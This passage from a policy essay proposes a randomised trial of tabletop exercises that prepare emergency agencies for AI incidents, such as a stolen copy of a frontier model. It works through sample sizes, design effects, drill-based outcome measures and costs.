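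Cyber teams are a closer comparison than hospitals, because they face opponents who adapt and would often be the first to investigate an AI agent's attack. However, the students in the study by Borchers and colleagues worked through a sequence of up to 18 predefined tasks. When an AI agent is responsible for an attack, real teams can use their existing procedures to isolate a computer or preserve evidence. Those procedures would help them less in deciding whether to switch off a data centre that thousands of other customers use.

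Exercises may not be the best way to prepare people who have a small part in the response. *Maintaining Preparedness to Severe Though Infrequent Threats* reports that staff in Israeli emergency departments were highly knowledgeable about hazardous-material incidents, although most rarely take part in one. This may be because each department keeps checklists, information about each type of material and the national poison centre's number within reach. Staff also use the same basic plan as for other mass-casualty events, so they have less to remember.

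A similar sheet for AI incidents could tell a duty officer what to ask the caller, whom to wake and what evidence to preserve. It would cost much less than training every duty officer in the country. However, the researchers did not test whether the checklists caused the high level of knowledge. Somebody would also first have to write an AI version that works, and an exercise would be a good way to find its mistakes.

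### A trial with 32 agencies

A randomised trial could show whether an exercise improves an agency's preparedness for the parts of an AI event that have checkable answers. Researchers would recruit agencies with similar duties, such as American state and city emergency offices, and randomly assign half of them to an AI exercise with proper follow-up. National governments would be less suitable, since there are few of them and their powers differ too much.

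All the agencies would receive a written list of the four readiness questions, but those in the control group would hold their exercise a year after the others. The trial would therefore measure what the exercise adds to a cheap document. Promising every agency an exercise should also make recruitment easier.

To calculate how many people the trial needs, researchers first choose the smallest effect they want to be able to detect. Half a standard deviation is a reasonable target, a little below the average effect of debriefs in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's meta-analysis. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, each arm of the trial needs

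> 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 63 people.

This assumes that the participants are independent, but officials in the same agency share a boss, a plan and a contact list. Suppose the trial measures 15 officials per agency and the correlation between colleagues' scores is 0.2. The design effect, by which researchers multiply the sample to allow for this similarity, is

> 1 + (15 − 1) × 0.2 = 3.8.

Each arm then needs about 63 × 3.8 ≈ 239 officials, or 16 agencies. The whole trial needs 32 agencies and 480 officials.

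The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. Borchers and colleagues found the same value for teams completing tasks in their cyber exercises, but the correlation among officials in a government agency might be higher or lower. The table shows how the requirement changes with the correlation and with the number of officials the researchers measure in each agency.

| Officials per agency | Correlation | Design effect | Agencies per arm | Officials per arm |
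|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 30 | 90 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 1.7 | 8 | 120 |
| 15 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 16 | 240 |
| 15 | 0.4 | 6.6 | 28 | 420 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 10.8 | 14 | 700 |

Adding people from the same agency soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.2, the trial would need at least 13 agencies per arm even if every agency had thousands of officials. Recruiting three people from each of 60 agencies would require far fewer officials, although persuading that many agencies to join may be harder. *Disaster preparedness knowledge and experiences among nurses* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a tabletop programme for 90 nurses from 30 institutions. That is the size of one arm in the table's first row, so recruitment on that scale is possible.

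Some agencies will drop out. If the researchers expect to lose a fifth of them, they should recruit 20 per arm instead of 16.

### Outcomes that don't depend on opinion

The main outcome could be how officials perform in an unannounced test. Six months after the exercise, callers would ring all 15 officials in an agency on the same afternoon, so that none could warn the others. Each caller would say that the call is a drill and report that somebody has found an unauthorised copy of a frontier model on a rented server. The official would have 30 minutes to respond.

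The callers award up to ten points for actions that the researchers specified before the trial. An official might get two points for reaching the correct lead agency, two for finding a working contact at the cloud company and two for identifying the legal power that would apply if the company refused to help. The remaining points could be for recording the evidence and alerting a deputy. An official who doesn't know an answer but finds it in the agency's plan gets full marks, because she should do the same in a real event.

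Another call, made at three in the morning like the retest of the contact list, would show how quickly the whole agency can respond. As in New York, one or two people at each agency would need to know about the drill in advance, so that it couldn't interfere with a real emergency or lead anyone to close a customer's account.

Documents would show whether the exercise had changed the institution as well as the people. Before the trial and a year later, each agency would provide its emergency plan, its contact list and any agreements with companies. Two outside reviewers, who don't know which agencies had exercised, would check for:

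- a named lead agency and deputy
- a contact at each large cloud company that answers at any hour
- the legal basis for each emergency power
- an escalation threshold that two readers interpret in the same way
- an owner and a date for each unfinished action

Documents and night-time calls provide one result per agency, however many officials it has, so 32 agencies would provide only 32 results. Suppose 20% of the control agencies have a usable escalation threshold after a year. With 16 agencies per arm, the trial could reliably detect an effect only if about 65% of the exercised agencies had one. It would need about 36 agencies per arm to detect a rise from 20% to 50%. Researchers who care most about changed plans would therefore need to recruit more than 70 agencies, or accept that the smaller trial could miss a worthwhile effect.

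The number of exercises is realistic. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (2007) describes 31 tabletop exercises that Dausey, Buehler and Lurie ran with American state and local health departments between 2003 and 2006. At the $60,000 that AI Safety Asia requested for its session, 16 exercises would cost $960,000, excluding evaluation, and the control group's exercises would cost the same a year later.

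A cheaper experiment could be run within an exercise that is already planned. *Integrating a framework for conducting public health systems research*, a study of a statewide exercise in California, proposes that organisers randomly assign injects to agencies. In an AI exercise, half the agencies could learn early that a criminal had copied the model, while the others responded without knowing who was responsible. This would show how much slow attribution delays a response, but not whether the exercise improved preparedness.

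The trial would need a longer follow-up to reach Kirkpatrick's fourth level. Researchers could ask the agencies to keep the same log for every real incident involving AI over the next three years, including when they received the report, when someone took charge and when the harm stopped. Most incidents would be ordinary fraud or hacking, and their severity would vary between agencies. But even a modest number of logs would let researchers compare how agencies that exercised early and agencies that had to wait responded to real incidents.
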